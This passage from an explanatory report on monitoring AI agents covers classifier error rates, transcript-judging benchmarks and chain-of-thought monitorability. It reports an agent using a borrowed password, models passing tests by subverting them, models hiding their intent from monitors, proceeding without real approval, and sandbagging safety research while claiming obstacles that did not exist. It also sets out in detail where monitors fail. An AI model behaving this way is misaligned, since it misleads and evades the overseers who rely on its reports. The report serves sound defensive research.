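The two stages together can never catch a larger share of overeager actions than the first stage does alone (r₁), however good the second stage is. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage cut the rate of wrongly flagged actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed, measured on only 52 real cases, from 6.6% to 17%. In the formula, r₁ is 93.4% and r₂ is about 89%, so the two stages together catch 83% of overeager actions.

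An operator who cares more about misses than false alarms can let either observer raise an alarm on its own. If two observers each catch 80% of bad actions and their errors are unrelated, together they catch 96%, since both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But they also produce more false alarms, and the strong observer has to read everything. As a compromise that takes less computation, the operator can send the strong observer a random sample of the actions that the first stage cleared. This won't catch most of the misses, but it gives an estimate of how many there are.

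### Choosing a model from the same family or another

The calculation above assumes that the two observers make unrelated errors, which is least likely when they come from the same model family. An agent and its observer may also share errors if they were trained on similar data with similar methods, so a bad argument that misleads one may mislead the other.

In both Codex and Claude Code, the reviewer model comes from the same company as the agent. Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort when it was released in April, though OpenAI released a new version in the summer. Claude Code's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Trębacz and colleagues argue for a separate reviewer because its job differs from the agent's, and their reasons would apply just as well to a second copy of the agent's own model.

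There are practical reasons to choose an observer from the same model family as the agent. The company doesn't have to send its transcripts to a second AI developer, and it may not have access to an equally capable model from another family. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended. A weak observer from another family could therefore miss more than a strong one from the same family.

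GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint when it reviewed transcripts for METR. This is some evidence for using an observer from a different model family, but METR didn't give the same transcripts to an unrelated model for comparison. An observer's capability probably matters more than its family unless the agent's own model is under suspicion.

A company can use its own transcripts to test which second observer to add. Suppose the first observer misses 10 of 100 known bad actions, and two candidates for the second also miss 10 each. If one candidate misses the same 10 as the first observer, it adds nothing on this test, while a candidate that misses 10 different actions would catch everything the first observer missed.

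### Call 143 under each kind of review

Suppose the retailer runs the nightly repair in Claude Code's auto mode. The harness permitted call 143 under a rule allowing database queries. If the retailer had entered that rule as a narrow allow rule, Claude Code would run the query without sending it to the classifier.

With the rule removed, the classifier would receive the query, and the account name report_admin if it appeared in the command. It wouldn't receive call 138, because Claude Code leaves out file reads, and it wouldn't receive the password file's contents. The compaction after call 120 may also have removed the engineer's original request. The classifier might still object to the agent reading customer records, but it would have little evidence about where the login came from or what the job required.

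A trajectory-level observer could receive the task, the account issued to the agent, a summary of the early calls and the last thirty calls in full. At call 138 it might give a suspicion score of 3 out of 10, because a repair agent has good reason to open the job's settings. At call 143 the agent uses the same password to log in to a database outside the task, and the score might rise to 8. With a threshold of 5, the harness would block the query before it ran.

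If this observer instead read the transcript after every ten calls, it would reach call 143 only after call 150, about 15 minutes later at the run's average pace. By then the agent would have the twenty records, and the retailer could only stop it from copying them or reading more.

Because the engineer has gone home, pausing the run until someone answers would protect the records but probably leave the report broken in the morning. Blocking only that call and telling the agent why would let it continue with its own account, agent-71. The retailer should still alert someone, since the old password works and remains in the file.

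A hard-deny rule against using any account except the one issued for the run would make the decision much easier. An action-level observer would then need only the two account names, which ordinary software could compare without a model. Detecting misuse of agent-71 itself, such as a series of permitted queries that gradually copied the whole reporting database, would still require the trajectory-level observer.

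## How well observer models detect bad behaviour

An observer that blocks call 143 prevents a real breach, but it might also block hundreds of harmless calls in other runs or miss the next agent that borrows a password. Before relying on it, the retailer needs to know how often it makes each kind of mistake and how rare bad behaviour is.

### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Recall is the share of truly bad cases that an observer flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad. It depends on recall, on the false-positive rate f, and on the base rate b, which is the share of all cases that are bad:

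precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and ten of them are bad. An observer with a recall of 90% flags nine of the ten, along with some harmless sessions:

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

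If one in 100,000 cases is bad, an observer model with a 1% false-positive rate will raise about 1,000 false alerts for each bad case. Even if it catches every bad case, more than 99% of its alerts will be false.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report the same effect for a detector of failed agent runs. At a false-positive rate of 10%, its precision is 25% if one run in 20 fails, but 6% if one in 100 does. They recommend using the detector's scores to decide which runs people should read first.

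Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. If an observer raises no false alarms on n harmless sessions, its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a company would need about 30,000 sessions known to be harmless, with no false alarms.

### Error rates for Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions. This rate is per action, so a false alarm is more likely in a longer run. If all 200 calls of the nightly-report run went to the classifier and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong block would be 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. This is tolerable in auto mode because a blocked agent usually finds another way to continue. The same rate would be a serious problem in a system that paged an engineer for every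 block.

The share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses varies much more from test to test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test with far worse results than any Anthropic has published.

| Test | Cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases | 52 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for | 17% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 1,000 generated attempts | 5.7% |
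| Anthropic, planted commands | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research, an AI safety company, with Anthropic | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues | 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The 52 real cases are probably the best guide to ordinary use, but the sample is very small. The classifier missed nine of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

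Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Over a third of the agents' actions were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Agents often made such edits when the command-line tool they expected was missing. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

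Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workloads. Their test also dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, but auto mode still lets most edits inside the project through without review. A company whose staff give agents vague instructions will probably see a higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%.

Some dangerous effects don't appear in a command's text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command that the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper's own system gives the reviewing model a short report of what a command changes, which was enough for it to block both. Reading the transcript more carefully would not have revealed the deployment tool's side effect, because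 the tool was a compiled program.

#### Measuring what the observer adds

A low rate of successful attacks may be due to the agent's own resistance rather than the observer. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which an agent encountered hostile text meant to take control of it. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without any permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models resisted almost every attack by themselves, so the test couldn't show much about auto mode's classifier.

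The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. The higher Full Access rate leaves more room to see an effect, but that mode also removes the sandbox, so the difference may not be due to the reviewer alone. Trajectory Labs tested Auto-review before its summer update, which could change the result.

### Judging whole transcripts

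Researchers usually test trajectory-level observers on transcripts that people have labelled safe or unsafe. R-Judge, an early collection, has 571 records of agents working in areas such as finance, programming and home devices. It covers 27 risk scenarios and ten types of risk, according to *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026). ASSEBench followed in 2025 with 2,293 records, which cover 15 types of risk in 29 scenarios according to *TRACE* (2026). They include both harm that an agent causes by mistake and attacks on the agent. ATBench, from 2026, consists of longer runs with many tool calls. *StepGuard* (2026) explains that ATBench's labels also include where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow.

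A good score on these collections is weak evidence of precision in live use, because they contain a much higher share of bad behaviour than a company would normally see. According to figures in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), 53% of records are unsafe in R-Judge and ASSEBench, 50% in ATBench, and 48% in TraceSafe, another recent collection. An observer that flagged 90% of R-Judge's unsafe records and 10% of its safe ones would have a precision of 91% on R-Judge. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 0.09% if only ten of 100,000 sessions were bad.

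The collections are also too small to test very low false-positive rates. R-Judge has 270 safe records, so an observer with no false alarms on it could still have a true false-positive rate of about 1.1%. Researchers would need about 3,000 safe records to establish a rate below 0.1%, and none of these four collections has half that many.

Researchers also have to prevent an observer from scoring well just by reacting to alarming words. *Agent Safety From Within* collected 2,075 transcripts from AgentDojo, a test in which some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. It counts a run as unsafe only if the agent completes the attacker's task. An agent that reads the instructions and ignores them counts as safe, so an observer that flags every hostile message gets those runs wrong.

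#### Evidence outside the transcript

An observer can judge a run much better if it can check what happened. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent, with 2,586 requirements that people had marked as met or unmet. One requirement was that the agent had checked a particular bank account before reporting a total.

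The system searches both the transcript and the final state of the user's data, and checks each claim against the source before relying on it. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, it found 97% of the unmet requirements (recall), and 94% of its flags were correct (precision). Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the two, was 0.96, compared with 0.65 for a judge that read only the agent's response.

These requirements mostly concern the quality of the work rather than its safety, and people had marked about 30% of them as unmet. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of roughly 2.7%. That rate is acceptable when almost a third of cases are bad, but it would produce about 2,700 false alerts a day in the earlier example.

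Naagarajan and Streif had much worse results with a judge that read only text. They asked a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters whether each of 660 customer-service runs had succeeded. Of these, 596 had failed, but the model called 99% of the runs failures. Its confidence in each verdict was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above successful ones. Success depended on the final contents of a database, and the agent could end with the same polite message either way. The Mistral model is far weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra evidence, but a stronger model would also have trouble finding a difference that isn't in the text.

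### Finding the faulty step

An alert on a 200-call run is more useful if the observer can also identify the call that caused the problem. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this on failed multi-agent runs. Annotators marked the earliest step whose error caused the failure, and models must read the transcript and name that step. The originally reported step accuracy was 25.5% on automatically generated transcripts, which average nine steps, and 8.8% on hand-crafted ones, which average 29.

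Newer models do considerably better, but they still choose the wrong step in about half of the short transcripts and most of the long ones. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these results:

| Model | Right step, short transcripts | Right step, long transcripts | Right agent, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
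| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |

The differences between models on the long transcripts may be due to chance. Those scores are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests the test used only 28 transcripts. If so, Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by four transcripts.

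Other work confirms that the task is hard. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna examine transcripts one step at a time, and its accuracy ranged from 16% to 32% across Who&When and a newer benchmark, TraceElephant. *FALAT* (2026) used a specialised search method and reached 46.0% on Who&When's short transcripts and 29.1% on the long ones. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found the critical step in only 24.4% of programming runs, which averaged about 120 steps. A larger test, Who&When Pro, is now available and has 12,000 failed runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

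Part of the difficulty may lie in how models give their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models as they read the transcripts. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, this classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short transcripts, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The model's internal activity contained information that was missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the method on large models. A company can apply it only to an observer whose internals it can access.

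#### Several errors in one run

In TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, a model has to find every error in a transcript and identify its location and type. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 transcripts. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, gave GPT-5.4 whole transcripts to read. On research tasks, it got both the location and the type right for 14.6% of the errors it reported. On the longer programming transcripts, the figure was 1.4%, and almost a quarter of them didn't fit in the model's context window.

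When the same model judged each operation separately, the scores rose to 61.6% and 63.8%. This is a large improvement from a change of method alone, but Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which developed the method, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test. They also used another model to translate their system's output into TRAIL's categories, a step the other systems didn't have.

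Judging each operation separately can miss problems that are visible only across the whole run. In one transcript, an agent failed to find two figures in a video and invented them. The step-by-step review detected the invention and a badly formatted tool call. A review of the whole run missed the formatting error but detected the poor search and the repeated, wasteful attempts, which the step-by-step review had missed. Madvil and colleagues therefore use both kinds of review.

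Sanayei and colleagues also report leading results on TRAIL, but the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable because they define location accuracy differently. Madvil and colleagues use the share of reported errors that match a marked one, a form of precision, while Sanayei and colleagues use the share of marked errors that the system finds, a form of recall. A system that reports only one obvious error per transcript could score very well on the first definition and badly on the second.

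### Why benchmark scores may not carry over to live use

#### Planted faults

Real faults are rare, so researchers often insert faults into transcripts, which also lets them know exactly what went wrong. Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of transcripts, each with a faulty and a clean version. Their system detected 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean versions. But people and programs that plant faults tend to choose recognisable ones.

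Anthropic's results suggest that synthetic tests can understate how much bad behaviour a classifier misses. The same classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic data thefts but 17% of real overeager actions. The two sets contain different kinds of behaviour, so the use of synthetic cases may not explain the whole gap. Real overeager actions are hard to detect because they resemble sensible problem-solving, and that resemblance is hard to reproduce in artificial cases. Anthropic also warns against treating the 7% from Apollo's synthetic attacks as a miss rate for real traffic.

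#### Disputed labels

People don't always agree on what counts as unsafe. ASSEBench's annotators labelled part of it under both a strict and a lenient standard, and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) puts the share of ambiguous cases at about 10%. An observer model that matched every lenient label could therefore score up to about ten percentage points lower under the strict standard without misreading any case.

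Labels for the faulty step are even less certain. In the nightly-report run, one annotator might choose call 138, where the agent found the password, and another might choose call 143, where the agent used it. A third might blame the compaction after call 120. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the TRAIL transcripts they examined have more than one marked error.

They also tested whether failed runs have a single decisive step, by checking after each step whether the correct actions could still rescue the task. Some step made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent gave up, and the usual convention was to label the point where it stopped as the decisive step. A rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their test sets.

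On Who&When, the best such rule scores only 16% on the short transcripts and 12% on the long ones, so the recent models clearly do better than they could from position alone. A company that builds its own test should first compare its observer with a simple rule like this.

#### Short transcripts

The nightly-report run has 200 calls, while Who&When's long transcripts average 29 steps. A longer run gives an observer more harmless material to search and more chances to make a mistake. Length may be part of the reason GPT-5.4's scores drop sharply on TRAIL's programming transcripts, although those tasks also differ in other ways. None of these benchmarks has transcripts nearly as long as the July ones from OpenAI, many of which ran to millions of tokens.

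#### Behaviour that nobody thought to label

A benchmark can measure recall only for behaviour that its creators anticipated. Before May 2026, few people would have written a test case in which agents used folder names in a package store to leave each other messages. If a benchmark had included such a transcript and labelled it "safe", an observer that correctly flagged it would have been marked wrong, with the flag counted as a false positive.

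Test cases from real use have a similar gap, because they leave out actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic collected its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The classifier may be worse at detecting actions that people missed.

Checking a random sample of live sessions won't easily produce a recall estimate when bad sessions are rare. If ten sessions in 100,000 are bad, a team would have to read about 10,000 to find one on average, and a recall estimate needs dozens. Agents that know about the review may also adapt to it, and recall measured on their earlier behaviour would then be too high.

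Anthropic has published one comparison from live use. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions in auto mode, 2.4% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

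### OpenAI's claims about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI says that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the July attack, and that current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how many false alarms the observers raised, and confirming the claims was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

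The missing false-positive rate matters especially here because the agents' assigned task was to attack software. An observer that flagged every hacking command would have caught nearly all the dangerous actions but also interrupted every legitimate test. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff pause flagged activity unless they can show that the alert is false. This would be hard to sustain if most alerts were false.

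The second claim is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because so many agents took part. According to METR, more than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. If an observer had a recall of only 10% for each agent and its misses were independent, its chance of flagging at least one of 50 agents would be 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. It would have only a 10% chance of detecting a single agent like the one in the nightly-report run. Success on the July attack therefore wouldn't show that the monitoring can catch an agent acting alone.

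#### Hindsight tests and forward tests

Testing a monitor on a known incident can overstate how well it will detect new ones. OpenAI revised its monitoring after the attack, when its staff knew what the agents had done and which signs had preceded it. They could have unintentionally chosen instructions or a threshold that suited this incident. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a monitor, each with an independent 10% chance of detecting a given incident. The chance that at least one version detects it is about 88%, but that version still has only a 10% chance of detecting the next incident.

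In a forward test, the team fixes the monitor, the threshold and the definition of success before it sees the cases, then counts every alert, including those on harmless runs. Apollo's work with Anthropic came closer to this. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were still synthetic, but Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to fit them.

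A hindsight test is still worth running, because a monitor that fails to detect a known attack is unlikely to be ready for a new one. OpenAI's results meet that minimum requirement. A stronger test would be to freeze the current monitors, have outsiders insert new incidents into ordinary research runs over several months, and publish the misses along with all the false alarms.

### Testing observers from the agent's own model family

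There is indirect evidence against using an observer from the same family as the agent. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models favoured their own output when judging text. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to grade code reviews by other Claude models, lists this tendency as a possible source of error but doesn't measure it. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, is also indirect evidence.

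Observers from the same model family as the agent do detect a good deal. Auto mode, which uses a Claude model to review Claude agents, caught 83% of the real overeager actions. Without a second observer from another family reviewing the same cases, nobody can tell whether it missed the other 17% because of shared blind spots or because they were hard to detect. The 1,053 planted commands are less relevant to this question because a Claude agent hadn't chosen them.

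The results from Sanayei and colleagues don't settle the question either. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the tasks, and the best of the eight judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a different family. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also the strongest model in the comparison, so it might have been the best judge whichever model had carried out the tasks.

Using a judge from another model family doesn't guarantee different errors. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests on Llama agents, a GPT-4o judge tended to blame an early step when the labelled step was at the end, and a Mistral judge did the same. This was mostly because the judges applied a different criterion for the decisive step from the one used for the labels, and models from several families could easily share that criterion.

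A fair test of whether sharing a model family affects detection would use agents and observers from two families, A and B, and give every observer the same transcripts. Suppose observer A catches 80% of the bad actions by agent A and 88% of those by agent B, while observer B catches 86% and 84%. The same-family pairs average 82% and the mixed pairs average 87%, so sharing a family lowers the detection rate by five percentage points. Each average includes both observers and both agents, so a stronger observer or an easier agent doesn't distort the result.

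The size of any same-family penalty will remain unknown until someone publishes such a test. A company choosing a single observer has better grounds for picking the one with the highest recall on its own transcripts, at a false-positive rate it can tolerate, than for choosing by model family.

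## Watching the agent's reasoning as well as its actions

OpenAI's internal monitors read an agent's reasoning trace, while the reviewers in Codex and Claude Code don't receive it. A trace can reveal why an agent did something, but it can also contain a bad argument that persuades the observer.

In the nightly-report run, the actions around call 143 show the agent using an account that nobody issued to it. The trace just before the call might read "report_admin must be the job's usual account", which would be a mistake that the retailer could fix with clearer instructions. It might instead read "this account isn't mine, but using it is quicker than asking", which would be a knowing breach and a reason to distrust the agent on other jobs. The trace might also not mention the account.

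### What a trace can reveal and what it can leave out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a real case of this kind in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra often asked the user's permission for certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, its trace showed that it had recognised the message as automated. An observer who saw only its actions might have thought it had mistaken the message for approval.

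Reasoning traces can also help distinguish honest failure from sandbagging, which is AI researchers' term for holding back on purpose. If an agent does poorly on a piece of research, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the skill or held back.

In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), then at OpenAI, gives two reasons why traces are so informative. The first is that the transformer, the design behind most language models, can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token, so on difficult tasks the model has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. The second is that models struggled to keep information out of their traces, even when researchers told them to.

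Neither reason guarantees a faithful account of what drives the model. An agent can take a simple action, such as reading a database, without writing anything down first. A trace can also give a plausible explanation that isn't the real one. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a rationale that looked independent of the change.

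### Early experiments with coding agents

OpenAI's best-known early experiment, described in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), was about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Researchers gave an agent a partly written program and told it to make all the tests pass, which it could do by finishing the program or by subverting the tests. OpenAI found that an observer model given the agent's reasoning trace, actions and final output was very successful at flagging when the agent subverted the tests. During training, the agent also discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every exercise.

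The researchers then penalised the agent during training for "bad thoughts" in its trace. Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the agent learned to hide its intent.

Suppose, for example, that passing the tests earns 1 point and a flagged trace loses 1 point. On a hard task, an honest attempt that succeeds 20% of the time earns 0.2 points on average. Hacking openly earns 1 − 1 = 0, and hacking without mentioning it in the trace earns 1. The penalty makes open hacking worse than honest work, but silent hacking still scores highest, and an observer that relies on the trace can no longer detect it.

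### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell what a model did, such as whether it caused harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced a set of tests for it. In these tests, one model performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the first did, and the researchers compare that answer with the known correct answer.

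| Kind of test | What the researchers set up | What the observer must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A controlled change, such as a hint in the prompt | Whether the hint influenced the answer |
| Process | A problem with few possible solutions, such as one that needs a certain theorem | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome | A task where software can check a property of the result, such as cheating on tests | Whether the result has that property |

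The researchers repeat each test with different inputs for the observer. A trace-only observer reads the task and the trace. An action-only observer reads the task, the tool calls, their results and the final output. A full-context observer gets all of this. The score, called g-mean², combines recall with the false-positive rate f:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − f)

An observer that catches 80% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An observer that flags everything scores zero, because its false positive rate, f, is 1.

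OpenAI found that observers that could read an agent's reasoning trace did substantially better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer traces generally made a model easier to monitor. Companies can therefore improve monitoring by having models produce longer traces, but this is expensive. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long trace sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power.

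OpenAI has since released datasets and code for the tests, although some tests rely on private data. It has also added results to the published reports on several older models. Other developers can now run much of the suite, which would make their claims easier to compare.

### GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI reported a substantial fall in trace monitorability when it released Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol was the observer in a comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower at most trace lengths when the observer was given only the trace, and at most output lengths when it was given the full context, as in OpenAI's live monitoring. Astra scored higher only when the observer was given the actions alone.

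Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. At the same effort setting, its traces were much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long traces of equal length, most of the gap disappeared, but a gap remained in one of the health tests and in a test of destructive actions.

Astra's wording also caused some misses. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it often described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but an observer looking for an admission would find less evidence.

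Astra's higher action-only score reflects a real improvement in two tests, where its final answers acknowledged the researchers' hints more often. In another test, both models smuggled the same confidential figures out in a document, and Astra scored higher because it hid them more crudely. A later model may hide them more skillfully.

#### Control over the trace

OpenAI also measures controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own trace. For example, researchers might ask a model to solve a physics problem while avoiding certain words in its trace or writing the trace only in lowercase. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't control its trace probably can't disguise its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave low scores as a reason for confidence in trace monitoring, but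 six months later Astra's results had undermined that reason.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions followed (AISI's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without a trace (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row measures problems by how long they take a person, much as METR's time horizons do. It may be the most worrying result, because a model that can solve half-hour mathematics problems without writing anything down can also do more harm that way. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

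In tests where OpenAI instructed the models to hide misbehaviour, Astra evaded observers that saw only the reasoning trace much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Observers that also saw the actions caught nearly all the sabotage but could not reliably catch sandbagging.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. This is partly reassuring, but a model can write out all the useful working and still leave out its purpose. At call 143, the agent could work out its database query in the trace without mentioning whose password it was using.

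#### Underperformance on safety research

OpenAI later found an unstaged case. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's report that Astra had abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist while helping with safety research. The traces of most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the sessions as misaligned.

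OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that this was strategic, and suggests that Astra may treat the safety tasks as dubious but avoid refusing them openly. Comparing the results revealed this difference, which reading individual transcripts had mostly missed.

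#### Possible causes

In September, OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, and quite confident that changes to the model's design had not caused the increase in its control over them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, distinguishes a model's ability to work without a trace from its control over the trace. A base model that predicts text better can do more without a trace, and some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and training on text that other models wrote can both increase control over the trace. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

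Some outsiders worry more about the design changes than about Astra itself. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can process text through repeated internal passes without writing out each step. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts fear other companies will copy and extend the technique until nobody can read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard.

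The November results still rest on indirect measures. Inc. Russia notes that in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading observers. But the trend has continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor evades trace monitoring better than Astra in some tests. He adds that observers that saw both the trace and the actions could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts.

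### Keeping graders away from the trace

After the 2025 experiment, the obvious precaution was to leave traces out of the scores used in training. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company had tried to follow this rule since it first developed reasoning models. A model rewarded only for its results has no direct incentive to keep an idea out of its trace. Pachocki says this is also the main reason OpenAI hides traces from users. If customers could read them, the company would be tempted to train the model to produce tidier traces, which would give it a reason to leave ideas out.

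The rule has become harder to follow because agents now reason while they use tools and exchange messages with people and other agents. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, and Pachocki writes that this makes the reasoning less clearly separate from the supervised work.

OpenAI has also broken the rule by accident. While it was training several models that it later released, graders (models that read a run and assign its score) received the models' traces. OpenAI discovered this when it built an automated check for the problem and applied it to past training runs. It concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

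Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. OpenAI's main evidence was that access to the traces made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on monitorability. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused.

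The remaining concern is about rare statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs. If the model revealed a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked down only the runs where it did, 15 runs in every million would be marked down, which is too few to change the average score noticeably. Over a very large training process, the model might still learn to stop making such statements, and its monitorability score might not change.

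The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress mentions of misaligned goals or similar warning signs. OpenAI had run experiments in which similar pressure didn't change the traces, and all but one of those experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. But they tested other properties of the trace, such as how confident it sounded, and the pressure might affect rare admissions differently. OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a trade secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much pressure the accident created.

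Anthropic made the same mistake, exposing traces to graders in 8% of the training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, written before OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, partly because OpenAI's models were willing to admit misbehaviour in their traces. An apparently candid trace is therefore poor evidence that graders didn't see the traces during training, and a company needs to check the training code itself.

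Redwood also warns against focusing only on this accidental error. Developers sometimes train new models on the output of old ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out. Grading a model's visible answers can also change how it writes its reasoning trace. Either practice could have a larger effect than the error.

### How much weight to give the trace

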